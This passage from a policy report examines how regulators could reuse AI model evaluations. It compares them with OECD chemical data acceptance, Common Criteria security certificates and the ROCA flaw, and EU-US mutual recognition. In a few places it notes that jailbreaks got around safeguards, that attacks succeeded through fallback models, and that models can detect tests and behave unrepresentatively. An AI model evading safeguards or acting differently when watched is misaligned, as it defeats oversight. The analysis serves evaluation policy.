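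If the new model qualifies, the Code's requirements for external evaluators before and after release no longer apply to that risk. The developer also does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the six-monthly updates to the AI Office are also no longer required.

Each of these concessions reduces what people outside the company see. The developer still has to run the benchmarks, decide that the risk is acceptable, and explain in its Model Report how both models meet the conditions. But the AI Office does not approve the comparison in advance, and no outside tester has to check it. A mistake in the comparison could therefore go unnoticed for longer than one in a full assessment.

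A reference model can also lose its status, for example if someone finds a reliable way around its safeguards. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. The clause does not require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime, although the developer's general duty to keep risks acceptable still applies. Six months is a long time at the current pace of releases, given that Fable 5.2 came out five months after Fable 5.

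### An illustrative benchmark comparison

The phrase "negligible margin of error" is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer uses a biology benchmark with 400 questions. The reference model answers 248 correctly (62%) and the new model answers 256 (64%). If we treat the results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 400) ≈ 0.034,

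or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed rise of 2 points, so it runs from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 8.7. The new model could be slightly worse than the reference or almost nine points better.

Passing the new model because a two-point rise is well within the error would reward developers for running poor tests. With only 100 questions, the standard error would double to 6.8 points, and the developer could dismiss a 13-point rise as noise.

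The wording better supports a stricter reading, in which the margin of error itself has to be negligible, and nearly seven points either way is hard to call that. The required safety margin also suggests that a developer should assume the risk is higher when the result is uncertain. On this reading, the developer would need a more precise test, or an argument that even a nine-point rise would not materially increase the risk.

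The Code's glossary also mentions sample size and statistical power as ways to show that a result is sound. Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. If the new model were truly five points better, this benchmark would show a statistically significant rise only about three times in ten.

By the same calculation, cutting the margin to one point either way would take about 18,000 questions. But both models answer the same questions, so the developer can compare them question by question. Suppose both models are right or both are wrong on 360 questions, only the new model is right on 24, and only the reference model is right on 16. The rise is still two points, but the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the top of the interval to about 5.

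Allowing no margin would be too strict. If a new model and an old one were equally able, the new one would have only about a 3% chance of scoring no higher on all of five unrelated benchmarks, ignoring ties. It would be better to decide in advance how large a rise is immaterial and require the test to rule out anything larger. Drug companies do something similar in trials meant to show that a new medicine is not meaningfully worse than an old one. The Code sets no such limit. If the limit were three points, even the question-by-question comparison would fail.

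### Whether small increases can add up

Suppose the developer releases four more models, each scoring two points higher than the last. Each step looks small, but the final model scores 72%, ten points above the fully assessed reference model.

Mowshowitz similarly doubted that the method behind Anthropic's own biology tests would catch a sudden advance before it happened. He described the results for Mythos 5.2 as a modest improvement and wrote that "the frog continues to boil", but he accepted Anthropic's judgement about this model.

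A developer can avoid the problem by comparing every new model with the last one it assessed in full, which would show the whole ten-point rise. The Code probably requires this but does not say so explicitly. A reference model from after the Code's publication must have completed the full assessment. The clause on lost references mentions "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment, which implies that a similarly safe model might not have completed all of it. A developer could reply that its model completed everything the Code required at the time. The AI Office could settle this by stating that a model that relied on the exemptions cannot be the reference for the next one.

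### What carries over between Fable and Mythos

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 should be the easiest case for reusing one model's test results for the other because, like the 5.1 pair, they differ only in their safeguards. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, the less restricted version.

Capability results mostly carry over between Fable and Mythos. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, Anthropic lists only the Mythos score. A regulator could use those scores to estimate what an attacker would gain by defeating Fable's safeguards, but they are a poor guide to what an ordinary Fable customer can do.

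The scores are not always so close. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, noted that Fable 5.1 trailed Mythos 5.1 by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anyone who used Fable to measure the underlying model's ability would have underestimated it.

Results from tests of a model's tendencies are less certain to apply to another model. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 deceived people or cooperated with misuse, and concluded that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same. That conclusion is reasonable for deception but less clear for misuse, since Fable's classifiers are meant to stop some of the requests that Mythos would receive.

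Safeguard results do not carry over from Mythos to Fable, partly because a different model, with its own weaknesses, answers some of the requests that Fable's classifiers flag. In most Claude applications, requests to Fable 5.2 that trigger the cybersecurity safeguards go to Claude Opus 4.8, and those that trigger the biology safeguards go to Claude Opus 5. Developers using Anthropic's API have to set up this fallback themselves. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests of the 5.1 release worked against a fallback model. A test of Mythos alone would probably have missed those failures.

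The Code allows a single assessment to cover several versions of a model. In a risk assessment, "model" covers the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with the fewest safeguards, and those in wide use. The Model Report must describe how the versions differ. Anthropic could therefore assess Fable and Mythos together, using one set of capability results and separate safeguard results.

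The similar-model rule is stricter because it compares one version with another. Mythos could not qualify by comparison with Fable, because Mythos has weaker safeguards. Fable might not qualify by comparison with Mythos either, because it is more widely available. An anonymous attacker can buy access to Fable and spend months looking for a way around its classifiers. If Anthropic gives Mythos only to vetted organisations, this difference in access may count as a materially different risk scenario.

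### When a result expires

A product can also change while keeping its name. Fable 5 went off sale soon after its release because of US export controls. On 1 July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it had returned with a new classifier, which blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak that had prompted the controls. In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards and cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%. Constantin (2026) explained in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had blocked almost all biology questions at launch and had now rewritten the rules its classifier uses.

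A safeguard test from June would therefore apply to a product that was no longer sold in August. A virology score for the underlying model would still be valid, because Anthropic had changed the classifiers but not the weights.

Under the Code, a developer must update its Model Report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. More training, new tools or more computing power for each answer could be reasons. Even if the model has not changed, a serious incident involving a similar model or a better test that casts doubt on the old one could also be a reason. When the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before customers get the changed version.

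It is debatable whether the August change to Fable 5 was large enough to require this. Most of the newly permitted questions were about everyday health and education, and the classifier still blocked fields such as virology and toxicology. This suggests the risk rose little, but Anthropic would need to test the new classifier to confirm that.

The American state laws instead require a new report when a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. California's law does not define "substantially modified".

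The European and Californian rules could treat the same release in opposite ways. If a company trains a new model that is weaker than its flagship but still above California's compute threshold, it must publish a new report in California, but the Code may excuse it from external testing. Anthropic could argue that California required no new report for the August change to Fable 5, because the classifier is a separate program and the model was the same. That argument would not work in Europe, because the Code's definition of a model version includes the model's safeguards.

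An evaluation meant for several regimes must identify the exact model and settings tested. Even the developer can get this wrong. Two days after publishing the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected which effort setting (how much work the model puts into an answer) gave Fable its best result on one test. An authority that had saved the first edition would have attributed some of Fable's results to Mythos.

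A record containing only "Fable 5, biology test, passed" would be of little use to a second authority, which would also need the model's exact identifier, the date and version of each classifier, the fallback model, the effort setting, and the tools the model could use. With those details, the AI Office could decide whether a June result still applied to the product on sale in August, and California could check whether the company's public report described the same version.

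## Chemical safety studies accepted across borders

Chemical regulators have relied on each other's test results since 1981. A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in Europe, Japan and the United States can usually study the pesticide's effects once and submit the same reports in all three places. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, runs this arrangement, called the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system.

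In May 1981, the OECD's governing Council adopted the founding decision, under which data from chemical tests in one member country "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment". OECD official Carregal Romero quotes this wording in *Experiences from the OECD with Hazard Assessment and Its Tools* (2025). The tests must follow the OECD's Test Guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The OECD explains that Council decisions bind every member that does not abstain. A regulator therefore cannot reject a qualifying study merely because a foreign laboratory did it. The duty applies to non-clinical studies for regulators, such as tests on cells, animals or soil, but not to trials in human patients.

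### The method, the laboratory and the inspector

The OECD has about 160 test guidelines, which set the method for a study before any company submits a result. They cover chemicals' physical properties, their effects on health and on living things in the environment, and how they break down. A guideline for a repeated-dose study, for example, sets out how many animals to use, how to choose the doses, how long to run the study and which organs to examine. Governments nominate the experts who draft and review each guideline. Industry, trade unions, and environmental and animal welfare groups also take part, but member countries make the decisions.

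Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a quality standard for the organisation that runs a test. The laboratory must identify the substance properly, follow written procedures, calibrate its equipment and archive its records. One person, the study director, is responsible for the whole study, and the OECD requires quality assurance staff who are independent of the study. These rules let an inspector reconstruct the study years later, but a laboratory could follow all of them and still run a test that gives regulators no useful information.

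The third part is government inspection, which another Council act added in 1989. Canada's Pest Management Regulatory Agency says that members must check compliance by inspecting laboratories and auditing individual studies, and that the duty to accept data extends only to countries that do this. According to the OECD, the duty also covers only products within the scope of the national inspection programme. If a government inspected only pesticide laboratories, for example, other countries would not have to accept its data on paint solvents.

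The laboratory does not have to be independent of the manufacturer seeking approval, which normally chooses the laboratory and pays for the study. Foreign regulators can still rely on the result because the manufacturer did not choose the method and a government inspects the laboratory.

Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997 by adhering to the 1981 and 1989 acts. A country normally begins as a provisional adherent and accepts other participants' data while it builds its own inspection programme. Once the OECD has evaluated that programme, the country can become a full adherent, and the others must then accept its data. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have become full adherents. A German manufacturer can therefore commission a study in India and submit it in Canada.

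### The fraud behind the laboratory rules

The laboratory rules grew out of a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, which was the largest private laboratory in the United States in the 1970s. Rosner and Markowitz report in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (2023) that it conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies for scores of companies, or 35% to 40% of all the tests done in the country's private laboratories.

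The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent an expert to a company's site because of mistakes and inconsistencies in the company's safety data. According to *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a history from RQA, a professional association for research quality, the expert found incomplete data, fabricated records and animals in unhealthy conditions. A wider FDA survey then found similar problems at other companies.

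The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered pesticides based on the laboratory's data, and it acknowledged that many of them needed lengthy retesting. In October 1983 a Chicago court found three former officials of the laboratory guilty of mail fraud and making false statements to the government.

The FDA first published its own laboratory rules in 1976 and brought them into force in June 1979. An international expert group led by the United States based the OECD's version on these rules, and the OECD Council attached that version to its 1981 decision. The timing mattered because governments were about to promise to accept studies from laboratories they had never visited.

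Inspection has not removed the risk of falsified data. In 2019, German prosecutors began investigating LPT, a Hamburg contract laboratory with GLP certification, after former employees alleged that staff had altered study results. Campaign groups then pointed out that LPT had done some of the studies behind the EU's 2017 renewal of its approval for the weedkiller glyphosate, though they did not show that those studies were false. Because the renewal applied throughout the EU, doubts about one German laboratory affected every member state. Countries outside the EU that had accepted LPT's work also had to consider their own approvals. To do that, a regulator first needs to know which laboratory did each study.

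### How the OECD calculates the savings

The OECD's latest estimate is that its chemical safety programme saves governments and industry about €309 million a year, mostly through Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). The estimate comes from *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), which used surveys of governments and manufacturers from April 2018. An earlier report, using data from 2006 to 2008, estimated the saving at €177 million a year.

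New pesticides account for about two-thirds of the total. Manufacturers told the OECD that a full set of tests for one pesticide costs about €21.5 million. With 11 new pesticides a year, testing each one once costs €236.5 million. The OECD assumed that companies sell each pesticide in an average of 3.5 regions, and that without MAD each further region would reject 35% of the data and require new tests. The extra cost would be

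2.5 × 0.35 × €236.5 million ≈ €207 million a year.

The same method gives savings of about €61 million for biocides, such as disinfectants and wood preservatives, and about €45 million for new industrial chemicals. Smaller savings, mostly from common formats for pesticide paperwork, bring the total to about €318 million. The OECD then subtracts about €8 million for staff, travel and meetings.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 35% rejection rate, which comes from the industry surveys. The saving on pesticides would be €59 million if regulators would have rejected only 10% of the pesticide data, and €414 million if they would have rejected 70%. The OECD considers its assumption conservative, because countries would be unlikely to accept so much data produced by methods other than their own. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what regulators would have done without the system,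 and manufacturers have an interest in keeping it.

The estimate also leaves out some of the benefit. The OECD calculated that the programme spares about 32,700 test animals a year for new industrial chemicals alone.

A similar calculation for AI would need the cost of an evaluation, the number of authorities that want one, and the share of results each would reject. That share may be low now, because the American state laws do not prescribe particular tests. Mutual acceptance would save much more if several governments required their own red-teaming or uplift studies.

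### One insecticide, two decisions

MAD requires a regulator to accept a study as evidence but lets it draw its own conclusions from it. Carregal Romero notes that MAD does not cover countries' assessments, which are not harmonised because each country's assessment has to fit its own legal framework. A country may adopt another's assessment but does not have to.

Regulators' decisions can differ widely, as they did on chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that farmers have used on fruit, vegetables and cereals. In the late 1990s its manufacturer, Dow, had an American laboratory give the chemical to pregnant rats and examine the brains of their young. Researchers at Columbia University later studied mothers and children who had been exposed to the insecticide. American and European regulators had both sets of findings.

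In July 2019 the EPA refused a petition from environmental groups to end the use of chlorpyrifos on food. It held that the evidence of harm to children's brains was not valid, complete and reliable enough, partly because it had been unable to obtain Columbia's raw data. About two weeks later, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could not set any safe level of exposure. It pointed to a change in young rats' cerebellums, treated the research on children as supporting evidence, and could not rule out that the chemical damages DNA. The EU ended its approval of chlorpyrifos in January 2020.

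The regulators were partly answering different questions. In Europe, a company has to show that its pesticide is safe in order to keep it on the market. The EPA was responding to a petition, and found the petitioners' evidence of danger too weak. Repeating the rat study in Europe would probably not have brought the regulators closer to agreement. European reviewers used the American study even though it predated the OECD's guideline for that kind of test.

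The American position also changed. The EPA ended the food uses in 2021 under a court order, and another court overturned that decision in 2023. A country that had adopted the American conclusion in 2019 would have had to keep revising its policy or explain why it no longer followed the EPA, but it could have left its decision unchanged if it had accepted only the studies.

The same separation between accepting a test result and judging safety would suit AI. The EU could accept SecureBio's virology score for GPT-6.2 Astra and still find the model's safeguards too weak. Even this limited arrangement depends on the score being a stable and accurate measure of the model, which is a safer assumption for chemicals than for AI.

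### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A chemical stays the same throughout a rat cancer study, which usually lasts two years, but Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards changed about two months after the model's first release. AI evaluators could adapt the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules for identifying the test substance, but their record would soon describe a version of the product that customers no longer used.

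The toxicity of a given dose of a chemical stays the same even when new uses expose more people to it. An AI model, however, can become more dangerous without being changed, as people find better ways to elicit its abilities. A regulator that accepts an old AI result therefore has to check whether the elicitation is still good enough, even if the test was faultless when the laboratory ran it.

The hardest difference to manage between testing chemicals and testing AI models is that some models can detect that they are being tested. A chemical affects a rat's liver in the same way whether or not anyone is observing it. A laboratory testing a model that can detect tests might follow every rule of good practice and accurately record behaviour that is unrepresentative, and inspectors would not find the error in the laboratory's files.

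Chemical test guidelines change through a long process of expert review, and an AI benchmark could lose its value before a similar process approved it. In October 2026, for example, the European Commission was consulting on an update to the test methods in EU chemicals law. The Norwegian Environment Agency's *Oppdatering av forordning om forsøksmetoder* (2026) describes a new test on mason bees, along with revisions to tests for skin irritation, hormone disruption and other hazards. Some of the Commission's changes replace test methods written into the regulation with references to the latest OECD guidelines. An AI law could similarly refer to a regularly updated list of evaluations, but this would only be a partial remedy, because somebody would still have to update the list fast enough.

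The chemical system also has a counterpart to the EU Code's rule on similar models. In read-across, a company uses test results for one chemical to predict the effects of another that is similar enough on scientific grounds. The OECD cites Stanton and Kruszewski (2016), who found that using read-across and related computer predictions for 261 substances had spared 100,000 to 150,000 animals from testing. Before the OECD published guidance on the technique, such results were generally useful only in the country that produced them. Read-across relies heavily on chemical structure, which gives toxicologists some basis for predicting effects. Two AI models with the same architecture can differ greatly in what they can do, so a developer needs new benchmark scores to show that they are similar.

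AI evaluators could copy Good Laboratory Practice more easily than the rest of the system, because most of its rules apply whatever the test is. They could write a plan before they start, make one person responsible for the study, have independent staff check it, and keep the transcripts for inspectors. The Industrial Bio-Test case is a reason to do this early, because few organisations can run demanding biology evaluations, and misconduct at one of them could cast doubt on the evidence for many models.

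When a method is still developing, the OECD sometimes standardises the report before the method itself. Its framework for "omics" studies, which measure molecular changes across whole cells or tissues, specifies what researchers must report so that others can interpret and reproduce their work. Carregal Romero stresses that the framework does not prescribe how to analyse or interpret the data. In October 2025 the OECD also released guidance to help regulators use reliable research that does not follow a test guideline. AI authorities could likewise start with the common report format that Christoph proposes, and make acceptance compulsory only for methods that prove dependable.

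## Security certificates for computer products

Like AI evaluators, security testers have to guess what a clever attacker might try, and the products they test keep changing. Even so, governments have accepted one another's security certificates for about 25 years. The certificates follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as operating systems, databases, firewalls and smart cards. The standard's sponsors explained in an early introduction that it brought together separate European, American and Canadian criteria and opened the way to worldwide recognition of results.

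### What a certificate covers

An evaluation starts with the security target, the vendor's document of claims about the product. It lists the exact version, the threats the product should resist, the security functions it should have, and how thoroughly evaluators should check them. A firewall vendor might claim that only authenticated administrators can change the firewall's rules, and exclude physical tampering.

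Vendors often base the target on a protection profile, which is a template of requirements for one kind of product. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) gives operating systems, databases and VPN clients as examples. Two VPN clients that follow the same profile are easier to compare because their vendors have made the same basic claims.

The target usually sets an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. At level 1, the laboratory mainly checks that the product's functions work as described. At higher levels, it studies more of the design and code and attempts more difficult attacks. A high level means the laboratory checked the vendor's claims thoroughly, but those claims may be modest. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites a version of Windows from 2004 that had a level 4 certificate, although its evaluation assumed that users were well managed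 and not hostile.

The vendor pays a licensed private laboratory to evaluate the product. A national certification body, often part of the government's cybersecurity agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate with a public report. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the process takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Buyers often think a certificate means more than it does, as Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, explained to Zorz (2026) in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*. A certificate shows only that a product meets the criteria its vendor claimed, within the scope the vendor defined. One network camera earned a Norwegian certificate on the assumption that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the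 camera's network interface, where many buyers would expect an attack.

A certificate showing that an AI model met its developer's own claims would likewise be useful only to readers who checked what those claims left out.

### How countries recognise each other's certificates

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) had 36 member countries by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some members issue certificates that all the others accept, and the rest only accept certificates. Britain stopped issuing them in 2019 but still accepts them. Its National Cyber Security Centre said evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole, and demand for certification in Britain was limited.

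Before a country can issue certificates under the arrangement, experts from other members watch its certification body handle real evaluations, a process called shadow certification. Members check the body again about every five years. Each body supervises its own country's laboratories. A German company that buys a product certified in Malaysia therefore trusts the Malaysian body to supervise the laboratory and other governments to check that body. The OECD's chemical testing system relies on a similar chain of trust.

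The duty to accept certificates is weaker than the duty to accept data on chemicals. Under the OECD's decision, members' data "shall be accepted", while under the CCRA each member "should recognise" the others' certificates. A member may refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its laws. It may also refuse one for a product that will protect classified information, but only for that use. For example, a defence ministry could insist on its own tests of an encryption device while the same country's tax office bought the device on the basis of a foreign certificate.

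A similar exception could exclude many tests from an agreement on AI, because governments treat most tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks as matters of national security. The exception matters less for firewalls, because classified information is a small part of that market.

In the terms used for AI evaluations, CCRA members accept the laboratory's results, its method, and the finding that the product met its security target, but they do not have to agree that the target was demanding enough. A hospital and a bank could accept the same certificate for a database, and the bank could still decide it needed a more secure database.

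### Why the members narrowed the arrangement in 2014

Under the arrangement's 2000 version, members recognised certificates up to level 4 for any security target. Under the 2014 revision, they recognise testing up to level 4 only if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, which governments, vendors and laboratories from several countries write together. For other products, members generally have to recognise certificates only up to level 2, even if the product was certified at level 4.

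The members said they wanted evaluation results to be comparable and reproducible at a reasonable cost. They also wanted to spare vendors from certifying one product several times against slightly different national requirements. The limit fits these aims because evaluations at higher levels depend more on the evaluator's skill and judgement. Two good laboratories might attack the same product in different ways, and a foreign authority would have trouble comparing their results. A joint profile reduces this problem by specifying which tests to run.

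When the members agreed on their plans in Paris, all supported joint profiles, but two countries objected to the level 2 limit for other products (CCRA, 2012).

The change also took five years. The members agreed on the plan in September 2012, the first joint profiles (for drive encryption, network devices and firewalls) came out in February 2015, and the transition to the new rules ended in September 2017. Firewalls were a familiar technology, and about ten countries were working on each profile. AI authorities would have to agree on much newer tests, so they would probably do better to start with a few narrow tests than with a complete safety evaluation.

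Under SOG-IS (2010), some European countries had already agreed to recognise each other's certificates at higher levels, especially for smart cards. The EU then used that experience to build its own scheme, the EUCC, which also applies the Common Criteria. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains in its guide *EUCC* that the scheme has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". Laboratories need accreditation for either level, and for "high" they also need authorisation from a national authority. All EU countries recognise the resulting certificates. The EU's older national schemes had to stop issuing new certificates in March 2026, according to *One Year of EUCC* (2026) by atsec, a company that tests and certifies products.

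The countries outside the EU had agreed to recognise those older schemes, so they needed a new arrangement. They now accept an EUCC certificate as before if it comes from a public body that already issues CCRA certificates. If a private body issues it, the national authority must also have overseen that particular certificate. ENISA calls this a short-term solution and says that full mutual recognition will need more work. Both sides already use the same technical standard, and the main issue they still have to settle is who supervises the certifiers. A common standard for AI evaluations would also leave the question of supervision open.

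### The ROCA flaw

In 2017, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in a cryptographic library that the German chipmaker Infineon supplied for its security chips. They named the attack ROCA, for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack". *ROCA*, a page by the research group CRoCS, dates the flaw to 2012 or earlier and notes that some affected devices had Common Criteria certificates at level 5 with additional requirements.

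The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signatures. An RSA public key contains a large number N, which is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. Anyone who recovers p and q from N can forge the owner's signature. This is normally impractical because there are far too many possible primes to try. Infineon's library, however, chose only primes of the form

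p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is a fixed product of small primes and only k and a vary. That left far fewer possibilities.

Ansper (2017), in slides about the flaw, described how much computing an attack on a common 2048-bit key would take. By replacing M with a well-chosen smaller number, an attacker could reduce the possible values of a to 2³⁴, or about 17 billion. For each value, the attacker could use a mathematical method from 1996 to look for a matching k in about a fifth of a second. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, estimated that the whole search would take at most 100 years on one processor core, and half that on average. The work is easy to divide, so an attacker with 1,000 cores could expect to break a key in about 18 days.

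Estonia was especially exposed because its citizens use their identity cards to sign documents and vote online. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) reported 800,000 flawed cards. The police and border guard suspended the digital credentials on 760,000 cards. By the end of March 2018, people had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those in electronic use, according to the authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The authority knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

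### Why the evaluation missed it

According to Ansper, such a flaw could pass certification because a certificate does not establish that a product is secure against all known and unknown threats. The library did produce primes of the right length, so it would have passed a test of whether key generation worked. The flaw was a pattern in how it chose the primes, and to find it, an evaluator would have had to suspect the pattern or look for it statistically.

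Because both primes have the same special form, N also leaves a power of 65537 as its remainder when divided by M, so anyone who knew about the pattern could easily check a public key for it. Nemec and colleagues could identify a vulnerable key this way in microseconds on an ordinary laptop, without breaking it.

Evaluators had also had some warning. Bernstein and colleagues (2013) had broken 184 keys from government-issued smart cards whose makers advertised their security certifications, dozens of them with a technique related to the later attack on Infineon's keys. The keys were weak for a different reason, a faulty random-number generator, but the case showed that certified cards could produce weak keys and that outsiders could detect the weakness from the keys alone.

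Outsiders cannot easily find out which tests the laboratory ran on Infineon's library. Janovsky and colleagues note that laboratories' steps, tools and results are often confidential, and that the same laboratory usually does the later re-evaluations. They also criticise the practice of vendors paying the laboratories, which gives a laboratory a reason to pass a doubtful product. Bias need not be the reason the laboratory missed the flaw in Infineon's library, since an honest laboratory could have missed it too.

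Other manufacturers then built products on the certified chips. A card maker normally relies on the chip's certificate instead of having the chip evaluated again, which is efficient but in this case spread a single mistake through many products. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. Some of these references may not mean that a product contained the faulty library, but many probably do.

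The certificates were also little help in tracing who was at risk. In June 2017, an Austrian provider of electronic health services warned EU governments about two vulnerable products. The warning named the company that had assembled them, not Infineon, and Estonia's cards used a different chip with the same library. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections with online voting. Anyone reusing an AI evaluation would likewise need to know which other models and products depend on it, in case it turns out to be wrong.

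### Vulnerabilities in certified products

Janovsky and colleagues looked at certified products in general to see whether ROCA was an exception. Their software collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and matched them to the US government's database of publicly known vulnerabilities. It found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates, about 7%. The true share is probably higher because many vulnerabilities, particularly those in smart cards, never enter the database.

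Excluding smart cards, 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. Some of these were outside the scope of the evaluation, so the laboratories should not necessarily have found them all. The other 41% were already public when the product received its certificate. Vendors may have fixed some of them before certification, but the public documents do not show which ones.

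More demanding evaluations seem to help with the worst flaws. Products with higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average, though the correlation was modest (−0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1). The assurance level had no clear relationship with the number of vulnerabilities. The evaluations may not be the only cause of the lower severity, since vendors willing to pay for a demanding evaluation may also write better software.

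### Keeping a certificate up to date

A certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. When the vendor changes the product, the vendor analyses how the change affects security and sends an impact analysis report to the certification body. If the body considers the change minor, it extends the certificate with a short maintenance report. If the change is major, a laboratory must evaluate the product again, but it can reuse earlier results that still apply.

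This process can leave customers choosing between installing a security patch immediately, which may mean running an uncertified version, and keeping a certified product with a known flaw until the paperwork is done.

Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 maintenance updates for products that had developed a known vulnerability since certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and revised the instructions to keep it switched off. Another, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was first certified. Several vendors argued that a vulnerability was outside the scope of the evaluation, but gave their reasons only in the confidential impact analysis report.

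Since June 2019, CCRA certificates have moved to an archive after five years unless the vendor extends them. The EUCC adds duties to monitor certified products and to manage and disclose vulnerabilities while the certificate is valid. Both rules would be too slow on their own for AI, because a developer may change a model's safeguards within weeks of a test. The maintenance process would be worth copying if every authority that relied on the original result could see the impact analysis.

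### When several tests share a blind spot

One response to ROCA would be to have more laboratories test each product. How much this helps depends on why the tests fail. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a test misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If four tests are completely independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016,

or 0.16%. An authority could feel fairly safe after four clean results.

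Now suppose that half of the 20% comes from a cause common to all four tests, such as an assumption in the shared test method. In 10% of cases, this cause makes every test fail. In the other 90%, each test still misses the flaw about 11% of the time for reasons of its own, which keeps its overall failure rate at 20%. The chance that all four miss the flaw is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11⁴ ≈ 0.10,

or about 10%. That is more than sixty times the figure for independent tests.

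Most of the benefit comes from the first repetition. A second test of the same kind cuts the chance of missing the flaw from 20% to about 11%, because it catches the first tester's accidental mistakes. The third and fourth tests together remove only about one more percentage point, and a hundred more could not bring the figure below 10%. But if the authority adds one test that uses a different method and does not share the common cause of error, the figure falls to about 2%, even if the new test also misses 20% of flaws. Two tests with fully independent errors would miss the flaw 4% of the time, compared with about 10% for four tests that share a common cause of error.

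If more laboratories had checked Infineon's library by the usual method, they might well have passed it too. The researchers who found the flaw instead studied the keys that the chips produced. Estonia came to a similar conclusion about its own systems. *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (Schneier, 2017) quotes its recommendations, which included depending less on a single digital identity platform and encouraging the use of several alternatives.

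The same reasoning applies to the virology score for GPT-6.2 Astra. If four governments repeated the test with the same questions and elicitation, they would catch mistakes in running or scoring it, but their results would all share any weakness in the questions. They would probably learn more by accepting one carefully checked result and each paying for a different kind of test. Even those tests could all fail if the model recognised every one of them as a test.

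## Inspections of medicines and medical devices

A company that exports medicines or medical devices may have to show the same production lines and records to inspectors from several countries. To avoid this, the European Union and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's checks on these and other products, but only three of the agreement's six parts came into operation close to schedule. Five regulators later designed a single audit of device manufacturers that each could use under its own law.

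### The agreement of 1998

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) left both sides' standards in place, and laboratories on each side would certify products against the other's rules. Each side could still set its own level of protection and take dangerous products off the market.

The agreement had six annexes, one for each sector. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2006) explains that trade officials led the negotiations on the general text, while the American regulator for each sector handled that sector's annex. Each annex began with a transition period in which the two sides had to gain confidence in each other's laboratories or inspectors.

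| Sector | American regulator | Planned transition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Federal Communications Commission | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | Federal Communications Commission | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | Coast Guard | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 |
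| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | 24 months | Never in operation; EU suspended its obligations in 2003 |
| Medicine factories | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 3 years | Never fully in operation; amended version took effect from 2017 |
| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 3 years, later extended by 2 | Defunct in 2003 |

Telecommunications was a favourable case. OECD's *Contribution of mutual recognition to IRC*, a study of international regulatory cooperation, describes a market that was quickly becoming global and increasingly relied on international standards. Manufacturers wanted the annex because their products quickly became outdated. By June 2001, the United States had named 23 bodies to certify telecommunications equipment for Europe and 43 to certify electromagnetic compatibility.

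These annexes soon became less useful because the EU began to let manufacturers in both sectors declare their own products compliant. The boat annex covered only safety, so it stopped working when the EU added requirements on noise and exhaust emissions. An agreement on AI evaluations could fail in the same way if one side added a new risk to its law and the other side's evaluators had no authority to test for it.

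The three annexes that worked covered only about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had hoped to include.

### Why electrical safety and medical devices failed

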